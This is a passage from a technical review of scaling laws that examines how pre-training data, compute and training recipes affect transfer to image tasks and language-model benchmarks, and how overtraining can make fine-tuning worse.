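Accuracy on colorectal tissue again did not improve, this time with a different kind of pre-training and a hundredfold increase in data. ImageNet error fell by 4.0 points with the first tenfold increase and 0.7 with the second. But error on the household photos, taken in homes around the world, fell by 5.5 points and then 5.4, matching the steady logarithmic improvement that Sun and colleagues had reported.

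Wang and colleagues found no significant difference on the standard benchmarks between training on 10 billion and 100 billion pairs, but scores on tests of cultural diversity improved significantly. They suggest that the larger sample includes enough examples of rare things for the network to learn them. The continued gains on bird species fit this explanation, since many species are rare in web images. Microscope slides may be so scarce in ordinary web data that even 100 billion pairs include too few to help much.

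The rise in error on Caltech-101 is harder to explain. Wang and colleagues also fitted a curve to each network's progress during training to estimate its error after unlimited training. The estimates were 3.7% for 10 billion pairs and 4.6% for 100 billion, a much smaller gap than the measured one, so one pass through the largest dataset may have been too little training for this task.

### Power laws at a smaller scale

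By contrast, Yang and colleagues, whose additive law for visual transfer appeared in an earlier section, find that pre-training data affects downstream error more than model size or fine-tuning data does.

Their fitted exponents do not clearly support putting pre-training data first. For error rate, the exponent for model size was between 1.8 and 5.1 on the four target datasets, while the exponent for pre-training data was at most 0.62 on three of them. At an exponent of 4.9, doubling the model size would divide the model-size term by about 30. The exponents alone do not settle the ranking, because the size of each term also depends on its coefficient.

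Yang and colleagues' results are also compatible with a plateau at larger scale. They pre-trained on 5% to 100% of about 1.2 million images, so their largest set was a fifth the size of the smallest JFT subset in Abnar and colleagues' controlled runs. Their formula includes a floor, and they too saw the gains shrink as data grew. One of their target datasets, ImageNet100, consists of 100 categories from ImageNet, which also supplied the pre-training images. More pre-training data is especially likely to help when the two tasks match so closely.

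### Similarity to the visual cortex

A plateau also appears when the downstream task is to predict brain activity. Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, used eight sets of recordings from people and macaques looking at pictures. For each pre-trained network, they fitted a linear map from one layer's features to the recorded responses. They then measured the correlation between predicted and actual responses to new pictures, adjusted for noise in the recordings. As pre-training data grew, this similarity score, S, followed

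S = E − A · (X + 10^λ)^−α

where X is the number of pre-training images and E is the level that the score approaches. The term 10^λ keeps the formula finite when X is zero.

The team fitted the curves to more than 600 networks trained on between 565 and 1.4 million images. Results from 12 other networks, some trained on as many as 2.2 billion images, followed the predicted trend. This is a much longer extrapolation than most studies attempt, although a nearly flat curve is easier to extend. The 12 networks also differed in size, architecture and training method, so they do not isolate the effect of data.

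Further training on the recordings raised the score beyond the plateau. For a small Vision Transformer, the average score rose from 0.529 to 0.535, while ImageNet accuracy fell from 78.3% to 76.9%. Gokce and colleagues conclude that the limit comes from what the networks learn in pre-training and not from their architecture alone. The increase of 0.006 is consistent with this conclusion, but it does not show that much more improvement is possible.

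Using more recordings to fit the linear map had the largest effect, so the height of the plateau depends partly on the amount of brain data, just as the floor in a few-shot test depends on the number of labelled pictures. For four of the datasets, the fitted curves approach perfect similarity as the number of recordings grows without limit. In one of these, a set of EEG recordings, the linear map scored only about 0.25 with all the available data.

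## Can language-model benchmark scores be predicted from pre-training?

Developers usually compare language models on benchmarks such as HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible continuation of a short description, or ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. A pre-trained model can attempt these zero-shot or few-shot, without fine-tuning. As in the image experiments, the question is whether better performance on the pre-training task brings better performance on the test. The average score over many benchmarks mostly does improve, but scores on single benchmarks are much less predictable.

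### Predicting the loss first, then the error

In *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025) applied the usual two-step method to 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, trained on three public text collections (C4, RedPajama and RefinedWeb). The number of tokens per parameter, M, ranged from 5 to 640.

The first step predicts the loss on held-out text. Gadre and colleagues start from the additive law of Hoffmann and colleagues, assume the same exponent α for model size and data, and rewrite the law in terms of M and the training budget C. This budget is the number of arithmetic operations in training, roughly 6 · N · D. The result is

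L = E + (a · M^η + b · M^−η) · C^−η, with η = α/2

Changing M changes the coefficient but not the exponent. The second step converts the loss into an average benchmark error:

error = ε − k · e^(−γL)

Here ε is the error of a model with a very high loss, and k and γ set how quickly the error drops as the loss decreases.

The next table applies the second formula to the invented losses from the first section, with ε = 0.9, k = 3 and γ = 1.

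| Pre-training data | Loss | Benchmark error |
|---|---|---|
| Starting amount | 2.40 | 63% |
| 10 times | 2.20 | 57% |
| 100 times | 2.10 | 53% |
| 1,000 times | 2.05 | 51% |
| Limit | 2.00 | 49% |

The benchmark error levels off because the loss does, and a larger model would lower the level at which each flattens. With positive constants, the error given by the formula cannot rise as the loss falls.

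The method also assumes that two models with the same loss get the same score. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites earlier work in which models with identical pre-training loss differed substantially on downstream tasks. One alternative is to measure the loss on the benchmark's own questions, as *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) does.

### Averages and single tasks

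Gadre and colleagues fitted the error formula to six models, the largest with 1.4 billion parameters. They then used it to predict the results of a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on 138 billion tokens. Training that model took about 20 times as much computation as training the other six combined. The table shows the difference between the predicted and measured error rates, as a percentage of the measured rate. LAMBADA asks for the last word of a passage, and OpenBookQA tests elementary science.

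| Training data | Average of 17 tasks | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.14% | 29% | 15% | 17% | 80% |
| RedPajama | 0.05% | 5% | 14% | 8% | 26% |
| RefinedWeb | 2.94% | 26% | 17% | 2% | 82% |

The 0.05% error is probably partly luck. On the same data, the prediction for a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens was off by 3.6%. Leaving the largest of the six models out of the fit also raised the error from 0.05% to 10.6%. Loss was easier to predict. A fit that used about a tenth of the computation predicted it to within 0.7% for both large models.

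Averages are more predictable partly because overestimates on some tasks cancel underestimates on others. An average can improve smoothly while scores on some of its tasks stay flat or get worse. Gadre and colleagues also selected their 17 tasks from a set of 46, keeping those on which at least one model with 154 million parameters scored 10 points or more above chance, though they report that adding tasks near chance does not overturn their result.

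### Eighteen tasks out of 46

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reexamined the published results task by task. On 18 of the 46 tasks (39%), performance followed a nearly straight line after they transformed the loss. They sorted the other 28 into five irregular patterns. The table illustrates each pattern with invented accuracies for six models, ordered from highest loss to lowest, on a test where guessing scores 25%.

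| Pattern | Accuracy as the loss falls | Invented example (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | Rises steadily | 27, 31, 35, 40, 44, 49 |
| Inverse | Falls | 40, 38, 36, 33, 31, 30 |
| Nonmonotonic | Changes direction | 30, 35, 39, 37, 33, 30 |
| Noisy | Rises overall, with large swings | 27, 36, 29, 41, 33, 46 |
| Trendless | Shows no clear direction | 26, 24, 25, 26, 24, 25 |
| Breakthrough | Stays flat, then rises sharply | 25, 25, 26, 27, 45, 62 |

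CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, was one of the nonmonotonic tasks.

Some irregular curves may come from faults in the test. For at least some of their experiments, Gadre and colleagues used software with errors in its answer key for SIQA, a test of social reasoning, so Lourie and colleagues left that task out. A better model would disagree with such a key more often, which could look like inverse scaling.

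### How the choice of validation text changes the comparison

To compare models trained on different datasets, researchers have to measure every model's loss on the same validation text. Lourie and colleagues tried both C4, which is English web text, and a collection of code in 100 programming languages. The table shows which training data gave the better benchmark score at a given loss. CoQA consists of conversational questions about a passage.

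| Benchmark | Loss measured on C4 | Loss measured on code |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | No difference | C4 better |
| CoQA | RedPajama better | C4 better |

The models and their benchmark scores are the same in both columns. The result probably reverses because RedPajama contains much more code than C4. A model trained on C4 therefore has to be larger, or train for longer, to reach the same loss on code, and the extra size or training also improves its scores on HellaSwag and CoQA. The reversal is weak evidence about which collection is better, but it means equal validation loss is a poor basis for comparing them. Gadre and colleagues avoid this problem in their predictions by comparing only models trained on the same data.

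Patterns also changed between studies. Lourie and colleagues compared the results on ten shared tasks with those from 200 checkpoints in another project, DataDecide, whose models have 20 million to 1 billion parameters. Scores on CommonsenseQA were nonmonotonic in the first project but improved cleanly in DataDecide, where the questions had more answer choices. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, improved in the first project but looked trendless in DataDecide, because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. Scores on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, improved in both, but the curve's shape and the amount of noise differed greatly.

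The prompts, the number of worked examples and the model architectures also differed, so it is impossible to tell from the comparison which change mattered for CommonsenseQA. The comparison does show that a scaling pattern depends on the experimental set-up, not just the task.

### What the 39% depends on

Lourie and colleagues give no numerical cut-off for a predictable task, so another team could get a somewhat different share of predictable tasks. They also count breakthrough tasks as irregular even when an S-shaped curve fits them closely. That makes sense for a developer who has only small models, because the flat part of the curve doesn't show when the rise will come. A developer with results from both sides of the rise could count the same task as predictable.

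The range of model sizes also matters. Most models in the study had 411 million parameters or fewer, and many of the 46 tasks were too hard for them. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) finds that scaling laws exist even at a few million parameters if researchers tune the models rigorously, but a benchmark score can still be at chance when the loss already has a clear trend. With larger models, scores would probably rise on some of the tasks that showed no trend. Larger models would not necessarily remove every irregularity, since CommonsenseQA was among the 17 tasks with scores well above chance and its curve still changed direction.

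The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, partly because the 39% refers to single tasks. Gadre and colleagues had already reported that single tasks were much harder to predict than the average across tasks.

### Fitting accuracy directly to the training budget

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, left out the loss altogether. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters on up to 350 billion tokens, tested them on twelve popular benchmarks, and fitted

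−log Q = A / C^α

Q is the accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1. Plotted against the logarithm of the budget, Q follows an S-shaped curve, so the formula can describe a smooth version of the breakthrough pattern with only two constants.

Krajewski and colleagues fitted the law to the smaller runs and predicted runs with up to 6.7 times the budget. The predictions were off by 2.0 percentage points on average, ranging from 0.5 on SciQ, another science test, to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On HellaSwag, the prediction was off by 3.0 points. Accuracy there was about 80%, so 3.0 points is about 15% of the error rate, compared with 26–82% for Gadre and colleagues. Krajewski and colleagues fitted their law to many more models and extrapolated less far, so some of the earlier trouble with single tasks may have come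 from having too few models.

They also report an average relative prediction error of 2.0% for the direct law, compared with 6.4% and 6.7% for two versions of the two-step method. The 2.0% figure matches the direct law's average on just five multiple-choice tests, although they describe all three figures as averages over all benchmarks. They attribute the two-step method's larger error to mistakes that compound between steps. But its curves also fitted the smaller runs less well on average, so a poor choice of formula could be the cause instead.

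These results only partly answer Lourie and colleagues. The twelve benchmarks are a small and familiar set, and the fits excluded scores less than 5 points above chance. Krajewski and colleagues expect that tests that mix question types may show steps or reversals. Their law also depends on the training data. When they trained only on C4, models at every budget stayed at chance on code and mathematics.

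*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that no simple formula fits every task. Its method is a neural network trained to predict a model's future accuracy from its past accuracies and its losses on individual tokens. The network's average error over 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for S-shaped logistic curves. Neither approach accounts for what happens after pre-training. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that later training, for example to follow instructions, can shift scores substantially with no change in the pre-training budget.

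### The effect of data alone

Krajewski and colleagues fitted their main law to models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. At a fixed ratio, quadrupling the training compute doubles both the model size and the data. A steady rise in accuracy therefore shows that increasing both together helps, but accuracy might have levelled off if only the data had grown.

To separate the two, they also trained models at other ratios, up to 160 tokens per parameter, and fitted

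−log Q = A / N^α + B / D^β

This formula was off by an average of 1.8 points on held-out runs. The next table shows its HellaSwag predictions, calculated from the published constants.

| Training run | Parameters | Tokens | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 billion | 20 billion | 50% |
| 8 times the budget, fixed ratio | 2.8 billion | 57 billion | 66% |
| 8 times the budget, all spent on data | 1 billion | 160 billion | 60% |
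| Unlimited data | 1 billion | No limit | 68% |

Adding data alone still raises the predicted accuracy, but with one billion parameters it never passes 68%. If data and parameters grew together at a fixed ratio, it would approach 100%. The 68% limit is an extrapolation, while the third row is at the edge of the measured range.

The formula assumes that accuracy approaches 100%, because it has no term for ambiguous or mislabeled questions. When Krajewski and colleagues added a ceiling to their main law, the prediction error on HellaSwag fell from 3.0 points to 0.8, which suggests that accuracy on that benchmark has a ceiling. On GSM8K, however, the error grew from 5.6 points to 6.4.

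### How a smooth change in loss can look like a jump

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many apparent jumps in ability come from the way a test is scored. Gadre and colleagues restate their simplest case, a test that gives credit only if every token of the answer is right. If the answer has ℓ tokens and the average loss per token is L, then

accuracy ≈ e^(−ℓL)

In this invented example, the answer has ten tokens, and each tenfold increase in pre-training data halves the loss.

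| Pre-training data | Loss per token | One token right | All ten right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting amount | 0.80 | 45% | 0.03% |
| 10 times | 0.40 | 67% | 1.8% |
| 100 times | 0.20 | 82% | 14% |
| 1,000 times | 0.10 | 90% | 37% |
| 10,000 times | 0.05 | 95% | 61% |

The loss follows an exact power law, but the values in the last column stay near zero and then climb quickly. On a 500-question test, the first model would probably get none right, so its score would give no sign of the improvement to come. Scoring each token separately would reveal the improvement.

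The same formula may explain why the law of Krajewski and colleagues works. Taking logarithms gives −log(accuracy) = ℓL, so if the loss is a power law in the training budget, −log(accuracy) is one too. Krajewski and colleagues do not propose a mechanism, and this explanation applies only to tests that require an exact answer.

On multiple-choice tests, a model is correct when it gives the right answer a higher probability than any wrong one. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2025) points out that predicting accuracy therefore requires knowing how much probability goes to each wrong choice. If the right answer's probability rises from 0.30 to 0.40 while one wrong answer's rises from 0.25 to 0.45, the model switches to the wrong answer even though its loss on the right one has fallen.

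Lourie and colleagues cite two studies in which sudden improvements persisted even when the metric was changed. The exact-match formula also can't explain inverse or nonmonotonic tasks, because under that formula accuracy always rises as the loss falls. In those cases, as with the falling translation scores, the average loss must fail to capture something that matters for the task.

### Filtering and rewriting the text

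Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, changed the text itself, whereas the studies discussed so far added more of the same kind. They made 23 versions of a web collection, 14 by filtering and 9 by having a language model rewrite pages, and trained more than 2,000 models on them. They measured loss on various validation texts, not benchmark scores, so their results are relevant to the first step of the two-step method.

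They fitted the additive law of Hoffmann and colleagues for each version. The table gives the law's floor, E, and the coefficient B and exponent β of its data term as each filter is added to the previous ones.

| Dataset | B | β | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting collection | 1,537 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| Offensive pages removed | 643 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Badly formatted pages also removed | 442 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
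| Exact duplicates also removed | 157 | 0.16 | 0.05 |

Filtering lowered B, which reduces the loss, but it also lowered β, which makes the loss fall more slowly as data is added. Ten times the data would shrink the data term to about 59% of its value for the starting collection, but only to 70% after all three filters. A dataset that looks better in small experiments can therefore do worse in larger ones, and Ardalani and colleagues found that the fitted curves for different datasets often crossed.

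Whether the lead ever disappears depends on the loss floor, E. If only the data terms are compared, the starting collection would catch up with the fully filtered one at between about 3 trillion and 200 trillion tokens, depending on how the published exponent was rounded. If the fitted values of E are included, it would never catch up. But E is the least reliable constant. The standard fit put it below 0.1, which is implausibly low for natural text, in 59% of the 299 combinations of training and validation text that the team checked. A method that pulled E towards a theoretical estimate cut this share to 3.3%. The differences between filters remained, so the changes in B and β are unlikely to be just a product of bad fits.

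Removing exact duplicates left 83% of the text, but Ardalani and colleagues estimate that it cut the computation needed to reach a given loss by a factor of 100. They also estimate that the best number of tokens per parameter differs between filters by a factor of up to 182 at the amount of computation used to train Llama 3.1 405B. That is about 20,000 times the computation used in their largest run on filtered text, so the second estimate in particular is a very long extrapolation.

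Rewriting had a more consistent effect. The team used a language model to rewrite web pages as encyclopaedia-style articles, questions and answers, or textbook chapters. Mixing rewritten and original text gave a lower loss than either alone, though the best proportion changed with the training budget. For the question-and-answer format, β was 0.32 with only original text, 0.29 with only rewritten text, and 0.34 with one third rewritten.

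The team also tried a more flexible formula, in which the model-size term can change with the amount of data. That term grew with the data when the validation text was mathematics, code or a foreign language, and shrank when it was general text. The growth suggests that more web text could eventually raise the loss on those specialized or foreign-language texts. But the exponent behind this result was often unstable, and the team preferred the simpler formula, so this is only weak evidence that poorly matched data can do harm before any fine-tuning.

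## Can longer pre-training make a fine-tuned language model worse?

The translation scores that fell came from models pre-trained on text that lacked the target language. Longer pre-training on the same general text can also make a fine-tuned model worse, even though the base model (the model before fine-tuning) keeps improving. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) call this catastrophic overtraining in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. They use the term for cases where extending pre-training beyond a certain number of tokens lowers a model's performance after fine-tuning or some other change to its weights.

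### OLMo-1B at 2.3 and 3 trillion tokens

OLMo-1B is an open language model with about one billion parameters, and its developers released checkpoints from throughout its pre-training. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned a series of these checkpoints on Anthropic-HH, a collection of 180,000 instructions and responses. For each checkpoint, they tried seven learning rates and kept the rate that gave the best result on AlpacaEval, a test in which another language model judges whether a response is better than a reference response. They also ran standard benchmarks of reasoning and common sense, which this fine-tuning was not meant to improve.

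After fine-tuning, the checkpoint pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval than the one pre-trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on standard benchmarks such as ARC. Its scores were at the level of the checkpoint from 1.5 trillion tokens. Before fine-tuning, scores had risen throughout pre-training. The drop also appeared after fine-tuning on Tülu, a second instruction dataset. The differences are small. Each result is an average of three fine-tuning runs, which reduces the noise from fine-tuning, but all the checkpoints come from a single pre-training run.

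Longer pre-training did not lower scores on every task. When the team fine-tuned OLMo-1B to answer questions about pictures, its average score on five picture tests kept improving with more pre-training. But the models pre-trained for longer also lost more of their ability on text during fine-tuning, and they ended up worse on PIQA, a test of everyday physical common sense.

OLMo models with 7 billion parameters showed no decline with up to 3 trillion tokens of pre-training. This is a weak test, because OLMo-1B started to decline at about 2,500 tokens per parameter and the larger model had reached only about 430. The larger model would need about 17 trillion tokens to match that ratio, and nobody has shown that the ratio determines when the decline starts. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) examines a related problem, in which long training makes a network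 less able to learn new material. This problem appeared later in larger models, but the delay grew more slowly than the number of parameters. If catastrophic overtraining follows the same pattern, a 7-billion-parameter model would start to decline well before 17 trillion tokens.

### Why the curve can turn

Springer and colleagues explain the decline by two opposing trends. As pre-training continues, the base model's loss on general text falls more and more slowly, while a change of a given size to the weights does more and more damage, a trend they call progressive sensitivity. The loss after the change is the base loss plus this damage. Early on, the base loss falls faster than the damage grows, so more data helps. Later, the damage grows faster, so the total loss rises.

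The numbers in this table are invented.

| Pre-training tokens | Base loss | Damage from a small change | Loss after it | Damage from a large change | Loss after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 3.60 | 0.01 | 3.61 | 0.06 | 3.66 |
| 20 billion | 3.45 | 0.02 | 3.47 | 0.12 | 3.57 |
| 40 billion | 3.35 | 0.04 | 3.39 | 0.24 | 3.59 |
| 80 billion | 3.28 | 0.08 | 3.36 | 0.48 | 3.76 |
| 160 billion | 3.23 | 0.16 | 3.39 | 0.96 | 4.19 |

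The loss is lowest at 20 billion tokens if the change is large and at 80 billion if it is small. An experiment that made only small changes and stopped at 80 billion tokens would therefore show no harm from longer pre-training.

The team tested this account by training separate models with 15, 30 and 90 million parameters on between 4 billion and 128 billion tokens of web text. They lowered the learning rate to zero on a separate schedule for each run. The longest run for the 30-million-parameter model used more than 4,000 tokens per parameter, about twice the ratio at which Liew and Kato looked for a reversal without clearly finding one.

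The simplest change tested was adding random Gaussian noise to the weights, scaled in each layer to the size of that layer's initial weights. At any fixed noise level, the resulting increase in perplexity on web text grew steadily with the amount of pre-training data. As pre-training data increased, perplexity after the noise first fell and then rose, and with stronger noise the rise began at smaller data sizes. The noise is unrelated to any task, so a mismatch between pre-training data and task data cannot explain this result.

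They then fine-tuned the models on ten datasets. At a fixed fine-tuning learning rate, the weights changed by roughly the same amount regardless of the length of pre-training, so they could use the learning rate as a proxy for the size of the change. The curves for web text were again U-shaped. At high learning rates, the models sometimes also got worse at the fine-tuning task.

Developers normally tune the learning rate, and a model that has become fragile may do best with a lower one. The team therefore used the learning rate that gave each model its best result on the task. The next table shows whether the 30-million-parameter model still got worse at large pre-training sizes.

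| Fine-tuning data | Worse on web text | Worse on the task |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Yes | No |
| StarCoder-Python (code) | Yes | No |
| SIQA (social reasoning) | No | No |
| MR (film reviews) | Yes | No |
| RTE (whether one sentence follows from another) | Yes | Yes |
| TREC (types of question) | No | Yes |

The models therefore got worse at general text more often than at the new task. Springer and colleagues argue that the outcome depends on how the best learning rate for fine-tuning changes as pre-training gets longer. If it stays the same, performance on both eventually gets worse. If it falls slowly, performance on the task can keep improving while general ability declines, and if it falls quickly, neither gets worse. A developer can also choose a rate below the best one for the task, which protects general ability but means the model learns the task less well.

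### A linear model of the turn

Springer and colleagues also prove that such a turn can happen in a very simple network. The network multiplies its input by two weight matrices in succession, with no nonlinearity between them, and learns to reproduce a fixed matrix from noiseless data. That matrix breaks down into independent features, each with a strength σ (its singular value). When training starts from small weights, the network learns the features one at a time, strongest first. Each feature adds σ² to the squared error until the network learns it.

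Now add random noise with variance γ² to every weight of a network of width d. In the ideal case, each learned feature lets through noise that adds 2dγ²σ to the expected error. Learning feature n therefore changes the error after the noise by

2dγ²σₙ − σₙ² = σₙ(2dγ² − σₙ)

Learning a feature reduces the noisy network's error if the feature is stronger than 2dγ² and increases it if the feature is weaker. If 2dγ² is 0.5, learning a feature of strength 1 cuts the error by 0.5, while learning one of strength 0.2 raises it by 0.06. Because the network learns features from strongest to weakest, every feature after the first harmful one is harmful too. More noise raises the threshold, so the error starts rising earlier in pre-training.

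For fine-tuning, the proof assumes that the new task has the same features with different strengths. Features that the network learned in pre-training take on their new strengths, and features it had not learned stay at zero. A learned feature adds (σ_ft − σ_pre)² to the error on the original task, where σ_pre and σ_ft are its strengths in pre-training and fine-tuning. An unlearned feature adds σ_pre². Learning a feature therefore increases the error on the original task only if fine-tuning more than doubles the feature's strength.

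The theorem assumes that this demanding condition holds for every feature learned after the turn. Fine-tuning on a task that has no use for a feature would set the feature's strength to zero, which cancels the benefit of having learned it but does no further harm. The theorem is about forgetting, and the model cannot also explain the lower AlpacaEval scores. In the model, unlearned features stay at zero, so longer pre-training gives fine-tuning more features to work with and lowers the error on the new task.

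Regularization here means a penalty, λ, on moving away from the pre-trained network. With it, each learned feature stops at a weighted average of its two strengths:

(σ_ft + λσ_pre) / (1 + λ)

With λ = 1, fine-tuning moves the feature's strength only halfway to the value the new task requires. The damage to the original task falls to a quarter of what it was, and learning the feature does net harm only if the new task requires more than three times the feature's old strength. Longer pre-training therefore starts to do harm later. But the network no longer fits the new task exactly on that feature, because half the gap in strength remains.

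### Learning-rate decay and sharpness

The OLMo-1B result has a confound common to checkpoints from a single run. The 3-trillion-token checkpoint had seen more data than the 2.3-trillion-token one, but it had also reached a lower learning rate. Springer and colleagues acknowledge this, and it was one reason for their controlled runs, which all ended at a learning rate of zero. The schedules of those runs still differ, because a run that is eight times as long also spends eight times as long at low learning rates.

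The learning rate matters because it limits how sharp a minimum training can settle in, where sharpness is how quickly the loss rises when the weights change slightly. Near a minimum with curvature h, each step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηh. If h is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther from it than before. Halving the learning rate therefore doubles the largest curvature at which training can settle. Language models are trained with more complicated optimizers, so for them this limit is only a guide.

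Once a model sits in a sharp valley, small changes cost more:

extra loss ≈ ½ × (distance moved)² × curvature in that direction

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, tracked sharpness through the pre-training of five language models. They estimated it by adding slight noise to the weights and measuring how much the predictions changed. The developers of two of the models, SmolLM3 3B and Apertus 8B, had kept the learning rate constant for most of the run and lowered it only at the end. In both models, sharpness stayed flat during the constant period and rose steeply once the rate began to fall. When the team fine-tuned SmolLM3 checkpoints at a fixed learning rate, forgetting followed the same pattern. Forgetting did not grow during the constant period, which suggests that more data alone is not enough to make a model fragile.

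This correlation is good evidence that the schedule matters, but Rofin and colleagues say they cannot claim causality. Developers often also change the mix of training data near the end of a run. To test the effect directly, the team continued SmolLM3's pre-training for 2,000 steps, once at a constant learning rate and once with the rate falling to zero over the second half. Sharpness was similar in the two runs and, if anything, declined slightly. They suspect that the test was too short or that using different training data disturbed it. Another limitation is that they measure forgetting as the drop in accuracy from the base model to the fine-tuned one, so a strong base model can lose more than a weak one and still be more accurate after fine-tuning.

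*Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Yano, Kiyono and colleagues, 2026) gives a more practical comparison, between complete runs with and without a falling learning rate. It covers models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, pre-trained on several schedules and then fine-tuned to follow instructions. At 1 billion parameters, the constant rate gave a higher pre-training loss than the best decaying schedule (2.43 against 2.36) but a slightly higher average score after fine-tuning (54.4 against 54.1). At 8 billion, the average score was 55.0 with the constant rate and 53.9 with decay. The models trained with decaying rates were also two to three times as sharp as those trained with a constant rate.

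The 0.3-point advantage is small enough to be due to chance, although the constant learning rate also did better in most of the team's other comparisons. However, in the experiments described earlier, Qi and colleagues found that checkpoints from unfinished schedules did worse after fine-tuning on mathematics than models from complete runs. The choice of fine-tuning learning rate may partly explain the difference. Yano and colleagues tuned it separately for every model, and their constant-rate model with 1 billion parameters did best at three times the best rate for the others.

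### Different recipes with the same data

If the training recipe contributes to the harm, changing it should make a model less fragile without reducing the data. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, using models with 20 to 150 million parameters trained on 4 to 192 billion tokens. Their main method, sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. This steers training towards weights that can change slightly without raising the loss much. Each step takes about twice the usual computation.

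They compared SAM with AdamW, the standard optimizer, by fine-tuning a model from each on code until both had the same loss on it. For models with 60 million parameters pre-trained on 192 billion tokens, the loss on general text rose by about 0.5 with AdamW and 0.1 with SAM. The gap widened as pre-training data grew. To check whether SAM was simply learning more slowly, so that a long SAM run resembled a shorter AdamW run, they compared models with the same pre-training loss, and the SAM models still forgot less. On three of the five fine-tuning datasets, the AdamW models became more fragile once their pre-training loss had fallen to about 3.43, while the SAM models kept improving up to the largest data size.

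Ordinary training settings had a similar effect. In 60-million-parameter models trained with AdamW on 192 billion tokens, higher peak learning rates in pre-training led to less forgetting, even at ten times the rate that gave the best base model. Shortening the learning-rate decay also reduced forgetting. The base model was best when the decay took up 20% of the run, but forgetting was lowest at 5%, the shortest period tested. Both comparisons hold the amount of data fixed, so the differences must come from the training settings.

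The benefits extend to a larger model and to compression, which involves no task. Watts and colleagues took a version of OLMo-2-1B that had already seen 4 trillion tokens and trained it for another 50 billion with either SAM or the original method. The SAM model lost 31% less benchmark performance after fine-tuning on MetaMath, a mathematics dataset, and 35% less after fine-tuning on a newer Tülu collection. SAM did not help with MusicPile, a music dataset. When they compressed the models by storing each weight in 4 bits, the SAM model lost 40% less performance.

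Sharpness does not fully explain this. When fine-tuning moved the weights a long way, Springer and colleagues found much more damage than the curvature formula predicted, while Watts and colleagues usually found less than predicted. Both results suggest that the formula works for small changes to the weights but becomes unreliable for large ones, which are the most likely to do harm.

The choice of weight decay, the penalty on large weights, can also make a better base model a worse starting point for fine-tuning. The usual setting for language models is 0.1. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) varied it in pre-training and then fine-tuned the models on six reasoning tasks. The table gives the best value they tried for each purpose.

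| Model | Tokens per parameter | Best for pre-training loss | Best after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In the longer OLMo-2 runs, the pre-training loss was 2.609 with a weight decay of 0.1, 2.621 with 0.3 and 2.706 with 1.0. The models trained with 0.3 and 1.0 both did noticeably better after fine-tuning, despite their higher losses. This result concerns how well a model learns the new task, whereas most of the sharpness results concern how much it forgets. Han and colleagues found that stronger weight decay made it easier for linear probes to read information from the model's internal features and narrowed the gap between training and validation loss. Either effect could help a model adapt,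 but Han and colleagues did not establish which one does.

The weight-decay results show that pre-training loss is an unreliable way to choose between training recipes, but not that longer training is harmful. The weight decay that worked best after fine-tuning dropped from 1.0 to 0.3 as training got longer, so the usual setting of 0.1 seems to become more suitable in long runs and is a poor explanation for OLMo-1B's decline. Han and colleagues also caution that in very long runs, the benefit of a lower pre-training loss may outweigh that of adaptability.

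Developers can also reduce forgetting without changing the optimizer. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) found that models forgot much less general text when fine-tuning included some of the original pre-training data. Introducing the task data earlier in training also helped.

### Is the data or the recipe to blame?

The training recipe clearly affects how much harm longer pre-training does. In the SAM experiments, changing the optimizer removed the downturn in performance on some datasets within the range tested. But sharpness still rose with more data in the SAM models, only more slowly. Watts and colleagues therefore describe SAM as delaying catastrophic overtraining, and a longer run might still reach it.

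Yano and colleagues' results also raise doubts about blaming learning-rate decay alone. They trained their 1-billion-parameter model on 350 billion tokens and, separately, on 2 trillion. They did not set out to measure the effect of data size, but their scores allow a rough comparison within each learning-rate schedule. TruthfulQA tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions.

| Learning rate | Tokens | Benchmark average before fine-tuning | MMLU after | TruthfulQA after |
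|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 350 billion | 58.0 | 35.9 | 43.4 |
| Constant | 2 trillion | 60.7 | 34.5 | 38.7 |
| Falls to zero over the last quarter | 350 billion | 58.5 | 36.7 | 40.2 |
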